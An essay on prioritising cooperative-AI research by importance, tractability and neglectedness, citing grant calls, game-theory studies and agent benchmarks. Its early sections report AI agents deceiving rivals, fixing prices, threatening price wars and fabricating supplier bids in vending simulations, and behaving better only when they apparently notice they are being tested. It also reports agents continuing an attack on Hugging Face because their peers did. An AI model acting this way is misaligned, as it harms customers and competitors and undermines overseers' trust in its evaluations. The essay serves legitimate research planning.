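The Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't assume that differential progress is always possible. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* invites research on how far the beneficial abilities can be developed separately from the harmful ones.

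### Training for one trait can worsen another

Some recent evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an AI runs a vending-machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The AI starts with $500, according to Futurism. In the Arena version, several AIs run competing machines at the same location.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore removed this training for Opus 4.8, although it might have helped protect people from swindlers when an AI buys and sells for them. The table shows what Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

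| Behaviour | Opus 4.7, with the training | Opus 4.8, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and seeking power over rivals | Present | None found |
| Price fixing | Present | Present, but less frequent |
| Money sent to fraudulent suppliers | Much less | About 30 times as much |
| Prices agreed with suppliers | About half those Opus 4.8 accepted | About twice those Opus 4.7 obtained |

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026), a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that lying, illegal cartels, threats and refused refunds disappeared when Anthropic removed the training. This claim is too strong, because Andon Labs still saw Opus 4.8 fix prices. In one case it raised its main drink prices by about 34% after agreeing to collude. It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they did not keep to the agreed prices.

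The comparison is also confounded, because Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Some of its failures, such as leaving its machine mostly empty, had little to do with being too trusting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning made the model lose track of earlier events. It did much better with a lower reasoning setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's statement that the training contributed to dishonesty is therefore stronger evidence than the difference in profits.

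Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation. When it declined to do something unethical, it seemed to be avoiding a penalty rather than acting on principle, so its better behaviour may not carry over to a real business where it expects no penalty.

*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a critical review, argues that keeping a model naive cannot be the lasting answer, and that a model should learn how deception works without practising it. The review suggests that removing the training may also have made Opus 4.8 easier to attack with prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material an AI reads. Anthropic did find it somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7, although the company's other safeguards closed the gap in practice.

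The trade-off looked no easier in later models. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another Andon Labs simulation. Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 in competitive Vending-Bench while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model ethical. These results suggest that it had not fully succeeded by August.

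Two of Anthropic's other tests give some reason for hope. In one, an agent chose between options using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the other, each member of a group had facts that the rest needed, so the group had to trust a member who disagreed with the apparent consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for other models.

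Anthropic warns that simply making agents more suspicious would help on the first test and hurt on the second. But Mythos 5 did best on both, so a model can get better at spotting liars without distrusting everyone. It also proposed the contest favouring Rust, so judging others well did not make it impartial.

Training agents to work together can have side effects too. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to serve under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. The deference that helps a team carry out a legitimate task becomes dangerous when the team is doing something it shouldn't.

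### Measuring coercion

Sophia Hatz's project on coercive AI, the first grant on the Cooperative AI Foundation's early-career track, addresses this problem. The foundation explains that misuse of strong coercive capabilities could cause large-scale harm, but that cooperation needs some of the same capabilities, including the ability to make credible commitments. A single credibility score would therefore be high for both a reliable trading partner and an extortionist. A more useful test might give an AI the same way to bind itself in two tasks, one that rewards promises and one that rewards threats, and score each task separately.

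The foundation says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that separate desirable from undesirable uses. It also asks applicants to distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). Opus 4.8 had a lower propensity for price-fixing than earlier models, since it did so less often, but it was clearly still capable of it. A criminal who obtained such a model might only need to change its propensity.

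In 2025 the foundation also funded work on propensity, giving Mia Taylor of the Center on Long-Term Risk £74,344 to study how models acquire goals such as spite and to look for training that favours cooperative dispositions.

Even a good test of coercion could do harm, because someone who wanted a coercive AI could use the test to train one. Hatz could reduce this risk by publishing the scores and the general method while keeping the most useful tasks private, but her results would then be harder for other researchers to check.

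### Can a funder screen for dual use?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, which lists the exclusions for the 2026 joint call, rules out work that aims primarily to make agents more capable and has no clear safety motivation, even if the capabilities are general cooperative ones. The call will not fund a project that mainly delivers a more capable system and treats safety analysis as "secondary or post hoc", however the applicants describe it.

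Suppose a team proposes to build an agent that negotiates better deals, and to spend the last month checking whether it lies. The rule excludes this project, and the experience with Opus 4.7 suggests that it should, because an agent may become dishonest as it gets better at negotiating. Now suppose the team builds the same agent to find out which kinds of training make negotiating agents dishonest. This project could qualify, but if the team then releases the agent, the public faces the same danger as from the first project. The rule therefore needs a separate check on what the team will release.

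An earlier grant from the foundation, made under different rules, is harder to classify. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University received $150,974 for work on agents that quickly learn the norms and preferences of new partners. The main product is a more capable agent, but the plan includes testing from the start whether other agents can exploit it. A reviewer concerned about dual use would also want to know whether the agent could exploit its partners.

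One objection is that nobody can predict dual use from a proposal. The foundation says that scientific progress is often hard to predict. A reviewer might well have approved training an AI to resist swindlers, and few would have guessed that the training would make the AI less honest. A funder who rejected every proposal that could conceivably be misused would also reject most research on understanding others, because anything that helps an agent understand its partner could help it manipulate that partner.

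Reviewers only need to compare proposals, and some differences in their potential for harm are visible in advance. A tool that checks whether each side has kept an agreement could help a cartel catch members who cut their prices, but it is less useful to a swindler than a tool that finds the worst deal someone will accept. Reviewers can ask what happens if only one side has the tool, and whether the deal would harm people outside it. They can then weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit.

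A funder can also rely less on prediction by paying for a project in stages and requiring tests of harmful uses before each release. Anthropic did not foresee the effect of its business training, but it monitored the results and dropped the training from its next model. A researcher cannot withdraw a method after publishing it, so the tests need to come first.

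## Tractability: whether a problem will yield and the result will carry over to advanced AI

A problem is tractable if more effort from the field, such as another research group working on it for two years, would solve a good part of it.

Tractability is therefore different from ease. Running a new language model through the Prisoner's Dilemma takes an afternoon, but researchers could run a hundred such experiments and might still learn very little about how agents will treat one another when they do business for real clients. A problem can also be hard and still tractable. Building a simulated town in which thousands of agents trade would take a team of engineers two years, but they would know how to begin and would make steady progress.

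Personal fit is how well a particular person suits a problem. Proving that an agent runs the code its owner says it runs is largely a cryptography problem, so a cryptographer might make progress where a psychologist would make none. The psychologist's failure wouldn't be evidence of how tractable the problem is for the field. A student has to consider both tractability and personal fit, whereas a funder can look for someone with the right skills.

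Publishability can also mislead researchers, because reviewers like new ideas and clean results. One team may publish a clever protocol that no company ever adopts, while another may struggle to publish a paper showing that a popular test of cooperation doesn't work under realistic conditions, even though that result could save other researchers years.

### Testbeds, definitions and protocols

The 2026 joint call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners begins with testbeds, simulated environments where researchers can study interacting agents. The funders call them the first major bottleneck, because without realistic and reproducible testbeds researchers can't easily evaluate or compare progress on the rest of the agenda. For example, if three groups each test a new method for detecting collusion in a market of their own design, and catch 60%, 70% and 80% of the cartels, nobody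 can tell which method is best, because the third group's cartels may have been easier to detect.

Much of this work is engineering, so money and programmers should be enough to get it done. But the funders also want a principled account of when people should trust conclusions from a simulation. More programmers alone won't produce that account, because it requires comparing the simulation with data from real deployments, which companies may not share. The funders acknowledge a trade-off between the number of agents and their realism, and suggest using smaller models as stand-ins for the most advanced ones. But a small model may imitate a large one well in everyday trading and badly in a cartel. A proposal for "a realistic testbed" thus combines a tractable problem with a much less tractable one, and a reviewer should ask how much of the money would go to each.

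Collective agency is a harder problem. A group of agents forms a "collective agent" if it shows coherent goals, strategies or capabilities that nobody could predict by studying its members separately. The call invites formal definitions, but warns that several existing ones require more observations and interventions than is feasible, or rely on abstractions that are hard to apply.

An invented definition shows how this happens. Suppose a group of 20 agents counts as a collective agent only if it keeps pursuing the same goal whichever subset of its members a researcher replaces. Testing all 1,048,576 subsets one after another, at ten minutes per run, would take about 20 years. A thousand computers could finish in just over a week, but a group of 40 would need about a million times as many runs. The definition could therefore be correct but useless for monitoring a real network.

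A researcher could make the problem more tractable by testing the replacement of only one or two agents at a time. Replacing each of the 20 agents in turn takes 20 runs, and replacing every pair takes another 190. That is few enough to carry out, though these tests would miss a goal that survives the loss of any two agents but not of three.

The third case concerns protocols, the technical rules by which agents exchange messages and tasks. The funders observe that new protocols such as A2A tend to be designed more for usefulness than for security. They consider testing and strengthening existing protocols more tractable than designing a safer one, because each company wants the protocol its partners use, and switching away from a protocol gets harder as more software depends on it.

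Designing the safer protocol may be quite feasible, and the design may be publishable, but persuading thousands of companies to adopt it is hard. Someone who counts adoption as part of tractability, as the funders do here, would count the same doubt twice by also marking the project down for it under importance. However, if a protocol's flaw lies in its basic design, no patch will remove it, and a replacement may be the only real solution. It would then be best to start work on the replacement before the flawed protocol spreads further.

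### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Engineers can estimate how long a testbed will take to build, but nobody can estimate how long it will take to find a good definition of collective agency. One clever student might find it in a summer, or researchers might work on it for decades.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests a starting assumption for such problems, which is that over a wide range, each doubling of the total effort is about equally likely to bring the solution. Suppose researchers have put 10 years of work into finding a definition without success, and experts give a 35% chance that somebody will find one before the total reaches 1,280 years. Getting from 10 to 1,280 takes seven doublings, so each has about a 5% chance of success. The first doubling would take ten more years of work.

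Now suppose researchers have already spent 320 years on a problem with the same 5% chance per doubling. Another ten years would be a small fraction of a doubling and would have only about a 0.2% chance of solving it. Long failure is evidence that a problem is hard, while a problem that few people have tried may turn out to be easy.

The best source for the 35% is usually the record of similar problems, including how often researchers have found workable definitions for ideas as vague as this one and how long they took. The assumption also leaves out what specialists know about the particular problem. If earlier attempts all failed for lack of a testbed and a good one has just appeared, those 320 years are much weaker evidence about the next ten. A funder who backed 20 unrelated problems with a 5% chance each would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

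### Why a result from a simple game may not carry over

Researchers in cooperative AI can waste years even when they succeed, because a result about simple agents may not apply to advanced ones. A result from one setting or system transfers if it holds for later, more capable systems in real use.

Much of the evidence about cooperation between language models comes from matrix games (such as the restaurant game), in which each player picks from a short list of options and a table gives the payoffs. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these studies have typically used plain models prompted with a script, without tools or the extra reasoning components that turn a model into an agent.

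If the town's restaurants charged a fee of more than half a point for spare bookings, each assistant in the game would do better to reserve one table, whatever the other did, so hoarding should stop. But an assistant with a telephone and an email account could book the spare tables in other people's names, talk a restaurant out of the fee, or cancel a minute before the fee applied. It could also agree with the other assistant to swap tables, which would be better for everyone than any outcome the game allows. None of these moves is in the payoff table, so the game can't show whether the fee would work.

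Memory matters as well. In a repeated matrix game, the researcher usually puts the complete history into the prompt, but an agent that works for months keeps its own notes, which may omit a broken promise or attribute it to the wrong partner. A partner who has cheated may also come back under another name. A real assistant also has to guess the payoffs, such as how much each client minds a late dinner.

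The story around a game also affects how models reason about it. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* describes a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma between friends in which GPT-4 reasoned that it ought to cooperate because it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. Standard theory treats having no later round as a reason to defect. A researcher using only an abstract version of the game could have missed this reasoning.

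But not every change of detail matters. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments in which models played a Prisoner's Dilemma after learning how similar their partner was to them. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor made no qualitative difference. When cooperating gave the partner more, with the player giving up the same amount, the models consistently began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity. We would hope for both results from a player that understands the game, though every version was still formally a Prisoner's Dilemma.

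A cooperative result can also fail to carry over because nobody would deploy the agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* points out that others can exploit an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so developers would be unlikely to use it in most real settings.

### What tests of transfer have found

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models (GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2) play 1,224 ten-round matches with one another. The matches covered six families of games with two players and two options, and the models gave one-letter answers. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 85% of the most it could have earned under ideal conditions.

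GPT-4 did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma mainly by refusing to forgive. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and the cooperator got 0. When a partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Defecting in those nine rounds earns 90 points instead of the 72 from cooperating, but reduces the pair's total from 154 to 100. So a high score in this study does not mean that a model is cooperative. *Agentic Large Language Models* nevertheless summarises the wider literature as finding models surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest.

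Akata and colleagues then tested whether the behaviour persisted when they changed the set-up. They reordered and relabelled the options, changed the units from points to dollars or coins, and framed the game with different stories. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving in nearly every version, but it started cooperating again when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

In a game where two players must match but prefer different options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option against a partner who alternated between the two, so they matched only half the time. GPT-4 could predict the alternation from round five. When asked to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate as well.

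They also tested this prompt with 195 human players. In the matching game, people coordinated better with the prompted GPT-4 and scored more than those who played the ordinary version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores showed no clear difference. So the prompt's benefit carried over from artificial partners to people, at least in one game. The experiment leaves open whether it would carry over to agents with tools, lasting memory or more than two options.

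The Concordia contest tested a different kind of transfer, namely whether agents that cooperate in familiar situations also cooperate in new ones. It attracted 197 participants and 878 submissions (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*). The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored it, and Hammond and Clifton co-wrote the published results, so the evidence comes from inside the field's main institutions.

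*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which twenty-five teams submitted agents. Each team wrote the code around a language model, including the agent's memory and how it processed information, but all teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2. The agents acted in written stories with five basic plots: friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, workers considering a strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games such as the stag hunt.

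Teams could practise on public versions of these plots. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 versions the teams had not seen, with different places, times and numbers of players. In some, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent. In others, the agent was a newcomer among characters with their own habits, such as being stubborn or cooperating only with those who cooperated first.

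The average agent scored 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted the agents to those scenarios.

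These scores don't show what current agents can do, because they come from Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from 2024 that sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. The gap between practice and test performance is the more lasting lesson, although Smith and colleagues report it from participants' accounts rather than measuring it. A researcher who tests an agent only on the scenarios used to build it will probably think it more cooperative than it is. *MoralReason* (2025) makes a similar complaint about earlier work, which found that a model trained on moral choices in some games generalised to others. It argues that the training and test games were so alike that this result proved little.

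*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) came closest to testing transfer from games to agents with tools. The researchers measured how 41 models behaved in six games about effort, shared resources and group production. They then put each model to work in four teams of two or three agents, which analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report. The agents could run Python code, exchange files and ask other teams to redo their work, and all the teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10. Running every planned combination would have taken 49,200 simulations, which was too expensive, so the researchers sampled 17,388.

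Another AI model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The table shows the differences in these scores, adjusted for general ability. The first two rows compare models one standard deviation apart in a game, and the last row compares teams with and without a prompt to think about what other agents believe and want.

| | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
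| **Took more from the pool in the "O-Ring" production game** | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| **Made more effort in the "weakest-link" game** | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| **Prompt to think about other agents** | No clear effect | No clear effect | +0.023 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that behaviour in games robustly predicts how well the teams work, but the table only partly supports this. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game, where the player who makes the least effort determines everyone's payoff, wrote reports that were slightly more accurate but less complete and lower in quality.

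The O-Ring game has the most consistent link with the results, but the link is hard to interpret. Players spend from a shared pool to improve the quality of their own work, and the project fails if quality is too low. Under the researchers' formula, ten players who all spend the same amount must each spend about 6 of a possible 10 units to succeed. A player who takes very little makes failure more likely, so taking less is not a clear sign of cooperation. The statistics are also less certain than they look, because the regression has no term for other differences between models and so treats thousands of team results from only 41 models as separate evidence.

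The prompt provides better evidence, because the researchers could compare the same models with and without it. It moved agents closer to the best joint outcome in the games, much as a similar prompt had helped GPT-4 to take turns. In the science teams, it improved only completeness, and only slightly. The benefit seems to have lasted through several generations of models but to have largely disappeared when the task became realistic. However, a report's quality depends on many things besides cooperation, so the prompt may have improved teamwork without noticeably improving the report. The teams also shared one goal, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work for rival clients.

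Even within games, results can depend on which models are tested. Li and Shirado (2025) found that models trained to reason before answering cooperated less than ordinary models across six economic games, and that groups with more reasoning models earned less. Kumar and colleagues found no such difference on average.

Someone choosing a project can ask which changes the result would have to hold under: new wording, partners, scenarios or models, or the addition of tools and memory. A study that tests one of these changes provides little assurance that the result will hold under the others.

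### Theory and the "toy systems" rule

In 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that it could not know which work would matter for systems that did not yet exist. It named two warning signs: heavy dependence on properties of existing systems that were likely to change in later generations, and theory with assumptions so restrictive that it was unlikely to reveal anything about real advanced AI. According to its page on propensities, the foundation still welcomes theory and experiments with agents that learn by trial and error, provided that applicants explain why the results should apply to advanced agents in complex settings.

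The 2026 joint call is stricter and excludes "toy systems", meaning proposals that don't engage with the most advanced agents under realistic conditions. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives repeated matrix games and simple auctions as examples. Proposals to study these are eligible only if the applicants have a concrete and credible method for extending the results to populations of agents that use language and tools and have lasting memory.

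The two sets of advice partly conflict. A detailed study of how today's best agents misbehave in a realistic market would satisfy the 2026 rule, but it might depend on the kind of passing detail the foundation warned about in 2025. Probably none of the three studies above would meet the 2026 rule. Akata and colleagues used matrix games, the Concordia agents ran on a small model in text-only stories, and Kumar and colleagues used open models of modest size.

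The best argument for simple models is that they isolate a mechanism. Because their game had only two options and known payoffs, Akata and colleagues could show that GPT-4 predicted its partner's turn-taking and still ignored it. If two agents in a realistic market fail to agree, the cause might be a poor prediction, a selfish goal, a lost message or a software fault, and a researcher may never find out which.

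Theory can also outlast any particular model. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied players who submit programs that can read each other's code. In the restaurant game, each assistant could submit the program "book one table if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise hoard". If both submit it, each gets 1. An assistant that switches to any other program faces a hoarder and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. This argument doesn't depend on how clever the assistants are. The funders of the 2026 call still cite Tennenholtz's work in their section on commitments.

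But a theorem can hold up for 20 years without being applicable. Assistants from different companies will not have identical code, and reading a language model's billions of parameters doesn't reveal what it will do. Someone has to work out which weaker check would be good enough. The call covers this kind of work, since it includes research on ways to delegate to agents whose code "or other properties" others can check.

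A theorist can meet the rule by planning this step from the start. In the restaurant case, the theory predicts that hoarding will fall sharply once the fee passes half a point. A team could give current agents booking tools, memory and clients with different tastes, then check whether hoarding falls at roughly the fee the clients' preferences imply. It could repeat the test with several models and with scenarios it did not use while building the agents. If the agents evaded the fee with false names, the team would still learn something useful, which is that the mechanism also needs a way to verify identity.

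The rule still favours theorists who can find engineers and pay for computing, and it will reject some mathematics whose use nobody can yet see. A funder with a single call for urgent work may accept these drawbacks, but it would be a poor rule for the whole field.

### Two-year projects and fast-changing agents

Under the foundation's 2025 rules, a project could begin up to a year after the application deadline and then last two years. Its final results might arrive three years after the applicant chose the question, and publication could add to that. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study by Akata and colleagues in May 2025. Tilli, who works for the foundation, writes that its activities typically take years to have a measurable effect.

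Agents can change quickly enough to make a research question obsolete before the work is finished. In Anthropic's experiment with rival copies rewriting one program, Opus 4.6 usually failed to make peace, while the newer Mythos 5 almost always managed it. A student who had begun a thesis on why the Opus copies failed would have needed a new question within the year. Because the newer copies do make truces, it would have become more relevant to study what makes a truce fair to the users whose tasks the losing copies abandon.

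AI systems are also beginning to do research, and this changes which projects are worth starting now. Kumar and colleagues had agents analyse data and write reports, and they cite other projects that try to automate everything from the first idea to the finished paper.

Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and a year from now AI tools will make such work four times as fast. A team that starts today will have 12 months of work left when the tools arrive and will finish it in three, in month 15. A team that waits a year will need six months and finish in month 18. The first team's year of work has gained it only three months. That may be worthwhile if someone needs the answer urgently, or if the early work shows that the question was the wrong one to ask. Otherwise the team might have done better to spend the year on something the tools would not speed up.

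Some work takes time however capable the tools are. Researchers have to build trust with a company before it shares records of what its agents do. People with a real dispute need weeks or months to try out a mediation tool and see whether the agreement holds. By contrast, AI tools will probably soon be able to run the latest models through another set of matrix games in an afternoon, so this would be a poor main project for a two-year plan.

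Researchers can also design projects so that new models make them more useful. The Concordia teams submitted only the code around the language model, and the organisers made this code and the scenarios available, so others could rerun the contest with a newer model instead of Gemma 2. A rerun would show which failures came from a weak model and which persisted with a stronger one. A testbed that accepted only one company's 2026 agents could not be rerun with newer models and might be obsolete before the grant ended.

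Waiting for better tools is riskiest when other people will make the relevant decisions before those tools arrive. A researcher who finds a flaw in an agent protocol this year may be able to get it fixed while few companies rely on the protocol. In 2028 an AI system might find the same flaw in minutes, but by then thousands of companies may have built on the protocol, and fixing the flaw would break their software.

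## Neglectedness: whether the work would be done anyway

The Cooperative AI Foundation judges neglectedness by asking "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" People who call a problem neglected may mean that few researchers work on it now, that few will work on it soon, or that nobody would do the work without one particular person or funder. Any of these can be true without the others.

A problem that is neglected now may not stay neglected. For example, a new protocol that lets agents pay one another may have nobody looking for security holes in it only because it came out last week. Once banks adopt it, their security teams will start looking, and a doctoral student who began now may publish after they have fixed everything she found. A problem that several groups work on can also become neglected if they all depend on a grant that ends next year.

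Work that somebody else would do later can still be worth doing early. Say thieves would steal $3 million a year through a hole in the protocol, and the banks would close it in two years. A researcher who gets it closed after six months saves $4.5 million. If the banks would have closed it in seven months, she saves only $250,000.

Timing matters for work on agents because companies are deploying them so quickly. In June 2026, Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, thought agents were a few months from being common enough in the economy for the risks to become a real concern (Heaven, 2026, *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents start to interact*). If Shah is right, a result in 2027 could be worth far more than the same result in 2029.

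Whether work would happen without a particular person depends on who would take that person's place. If a laboratory has one post and two good applicants, the one hired makes a difference only to the extent that she does the job better than the other would have. Similarly, if another charity would have paid for a project, a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation frees that charity's money for its next choice, which may be nearly as good.

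The foundation says it tries not to fund work that would probably happen soon anyway, and admits that this is often hard to judge. Asking applicants what they would do without the grant helps a little, but they have an incentive to say they wouldn't do the work.

### The market test

One way to predict whether others will do the work is to ask whether anyone could make money from it. In its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it was unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, because such research can typically get funding elsewhere. The 2026 joint call made this a selection criterion called "philanthropic fit". Reviewers ask whether a clear "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. The partners expect market forces to deal with some multi-agent problems but expect others to "fall through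 the gaps".

The call does not define the three kinds of failure, but examples among agents are easy to find. A public record of agent failures would help every developer, including those who did not help fund it, so each may wait for another to pay. Companies might all prefer a more secure protocol, yet none wants to switch before its partners do. A retailer whose pricing agents have started to collude profits from the collusion, so it has little reason to pay for a detector. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang make a similar argument about AI research in general, pointing out that markets tend to undersupply public goods and may also avoid research that is risky and expensive to start.

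A market is more likely to leave useful work undone when the losses that work would prevent are spread across many companies. If a flaw will cost ten companies $1 million each and finding it costs $3 million, the search is worth $10 million to them together, but none of them would pay for it alone. If one company handled half the traffic and so bore half the losses, it would save $5 million and would pay for the search itself. A charity's money could therefore do a lot of good in the first market but very little in the second, where the large company would fund the search anyway.

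The joint call also excludes commercial product development, but the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners welcome open tools, as well as foundational work that may later have commercial uses. For-profit companies cannot lead a project, though they can join one led by a university or nonprofit. Other funders have different rules. In its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security, the Foresight Institute accepts companies but asks them to explain why they need a grant. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme is open to companies of all sizes, and one part funds open-source agents and reusable components.

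The exception for open tools makes sense because a company may solve a problem and keep the solution to itself. If a firm sells software that detects collusion but won't show how it works, researchers can't check it or build on it, so an open version could still be neglected.

#### Agent protocols

Companies already design protocols such as A2A without charitable help, because they want their agents to do business with other people's agents. They would therefore also design another protocol that makes agents more useful without such help. Security gets less attention, because a company that finds and publishes a vulnerability also protects its competitors.

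This gap may close once customers start losing money, because security firms can then sell them protection. But the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners worry that companies will be locked into insecure protocols by then. The case for a grant is therefore strongest for work on the period between adoption and the first large losses, and a reviewer should ask whether a project will finish in time.

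#### One company's team of agents

A company whose own agents keep overwriting one another's work has a strong incentive to fix the problem, and a start-up could sell it the fix. Companies would therefore do most of the research on teams of agents with a single owner anyway.

The exception is a team of agents that harms outsiders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, all belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI still had its reputation to protect, so a charity would need to find the part of the problem that companies won't fix for that reason alone.

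#### Agents from different companies

Suppose a buyer's agent from one company and a seller's agent from another meet on a third company's platform. If together they leak a customer's data or set off panic selling, no company has the full record of what happened or bears the full loss. Google DeepMind says that no single laboratory can solve multi-agent safety alone, and that most safety evaluations test models in isolation. Of the three cases, this is the one where charitable funding is least likely to replace money a company would have spent itself.

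Companies still do some of this research. Anthropic published its experiments on price-fixing sellers and on rival copies of a model, and no charity paid for them. But in each run of the rival-copies experiment, every agent was the same model, so it could not show how models from different developers would treat one another.

The market test is a forecast of what companies will do, and they can change their plans. Heaven observes that the budgets of Google DeepMind's research teams are far larger than the joint call's $10 million. Shah says the aim is to start research outside the technology companies, since academics can look further ahead and work on things that aren't "top of mind" in industry. This is plausible, but the problem is neglected partly because Google DeepMind has chosen not to spend more on it. If it did, it could fill much of the gap within a year.

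### Why researchers crowd onto the same problem

Academics work for credit more than for profit, so a problem with no commercial value can still attract too many of them. According to *The value of credit in science*, most economic models of this behaviour assume that scientists advance their careers through credit and that the community awards credit predictably. The first scientist to make a discovery usually gets all the credit.

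*Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) models how credit affects which problems researchers choose. In the model, each researcher picks one project from a set that varies in importance and difficulty, and those who succeed at the same project share the credit equally.

In an invented example, problem A is worth 10, problem B is worth 6, and each of two researchers has a 1/2 chance of solving whichever problem she chooses. If both choose A, at least one succeeds with probability 3/4, so the expected value is 7.5, or 3.75 in credit for each. If they split up, the expected value is 5 from A and 3 from B, for a total of 8. The table gives the first researcher's expected credit, then the second's, then the total.

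| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses A** | 3.75, 3.75 (total 7.5) | 5, 3 (total 8) |
| **First chooses B** | 3, 5 (total 8) | 2.25, 2.25 (total 4.5) |

Each researcher gets more credit by choosing A whatever the other does, so both choose it, and society loses half a point compared with having one researcher on each problem. The second researcher to choose A raises the expected value of the work there from 5 to 7.5, a gain of 2.5, when she would have added 3 on B. But she gets 3.75 in credit for working on A, because 1.25 comes out of the first researcher's share.

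Crowding isn't always a mistake. If B were worth only 4, splitting up would yield 7, and both researchers should work on A. If B were worth 8, one of them would move there without encouragement, because the move would earn 4. Pursuing credit leads them to the wrong choice only when B is worth between 5 and 7.5. A funder who rejected every crowded problem would therefore sometimes miss the best one.

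Kleinberg and Oren (2022) show in the journal version of *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that distorting credit can correct the researchers' choices. One method is to give a project more credit than its importance deserves. If B carried 8 points of credit but were still worth 6, one researcher would earn 4 there and leave A. A prize or grant for work on a neglected problem could have this effect.

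The other method is to divide the credit unfairly between people. Suppose that when both researchers solve A, the famous one gets all the credit. The unknown one can then expect only 2.5 from A, because she gets credit only if she succeeds and her rival fails. She can expect 3 from B, so she does better to switch, and the total rises to 8. This suggests that a student has more reason than a professor to avoid a crowded problem, since people may credit the professor even if the student did as much.

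#### What the simple model leaves out

Bergstrom, Foster and Song point out in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) that Kleinberg and Oren's model does not include time. In their own model, scientists race to solve one problem, and each must give up other work and pay a fixed cost to enter. Researchers with more skill and equipment tend to solve it sooner.

In their example, three linguists, Alice, Bob and Carol, can each try to decode an ancient inscription. The solution is worth 20, and entering costs each of them 4. Their scientific "capital" is 10, 5 and 4 respectively, and the problem's difficulty is 5. A linguist who enters gives up 1 unit of other work per unit of capital per unit of time. The expected time to a solution is the difficulty divided by the combined capital of the linguists who enter. If the unit of time is a year, Alice alone would need six months on average, while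 Alice and Bob together would need four.

Racers give up other work worth a combined 5 on average, however many of them there are, because a larger group gives up more per month but finishes sooner. Alice alone could expect 20 − 5 − 4 = 11. If Bob enters, they split 15 in proportion to their capital and each spends 4, which leaves Alice with 6 and Bob with 1. Bob gains from entering, but the pair's combined payoff falls from 11 to 7. His entry is good for society only if having the answer two months earlier is worth more than 4. It might well be worth that much when the problem is a hole in a payment protocol, but probably not when it is an ancient inscription.

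Carol would lose by joining them, so she stays out. A problem can have just two people working on it because the rewards are only enough for two, even if a third would bring the solution sooner. Bergstrom and colleagues also show that publishing partial results can slow down a solution, because some scientists may take credit for the easy stages and then leave. A problem with many publications may therefore look well covered when nobody is working on the hard part.

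Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biology, where researchers compete to find the shapes of proteins. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that they found a measurable disadvantage to not being first. This gives researchers some reason to avoid crowded problems, but it also gives those already in a race a reason to hurry.

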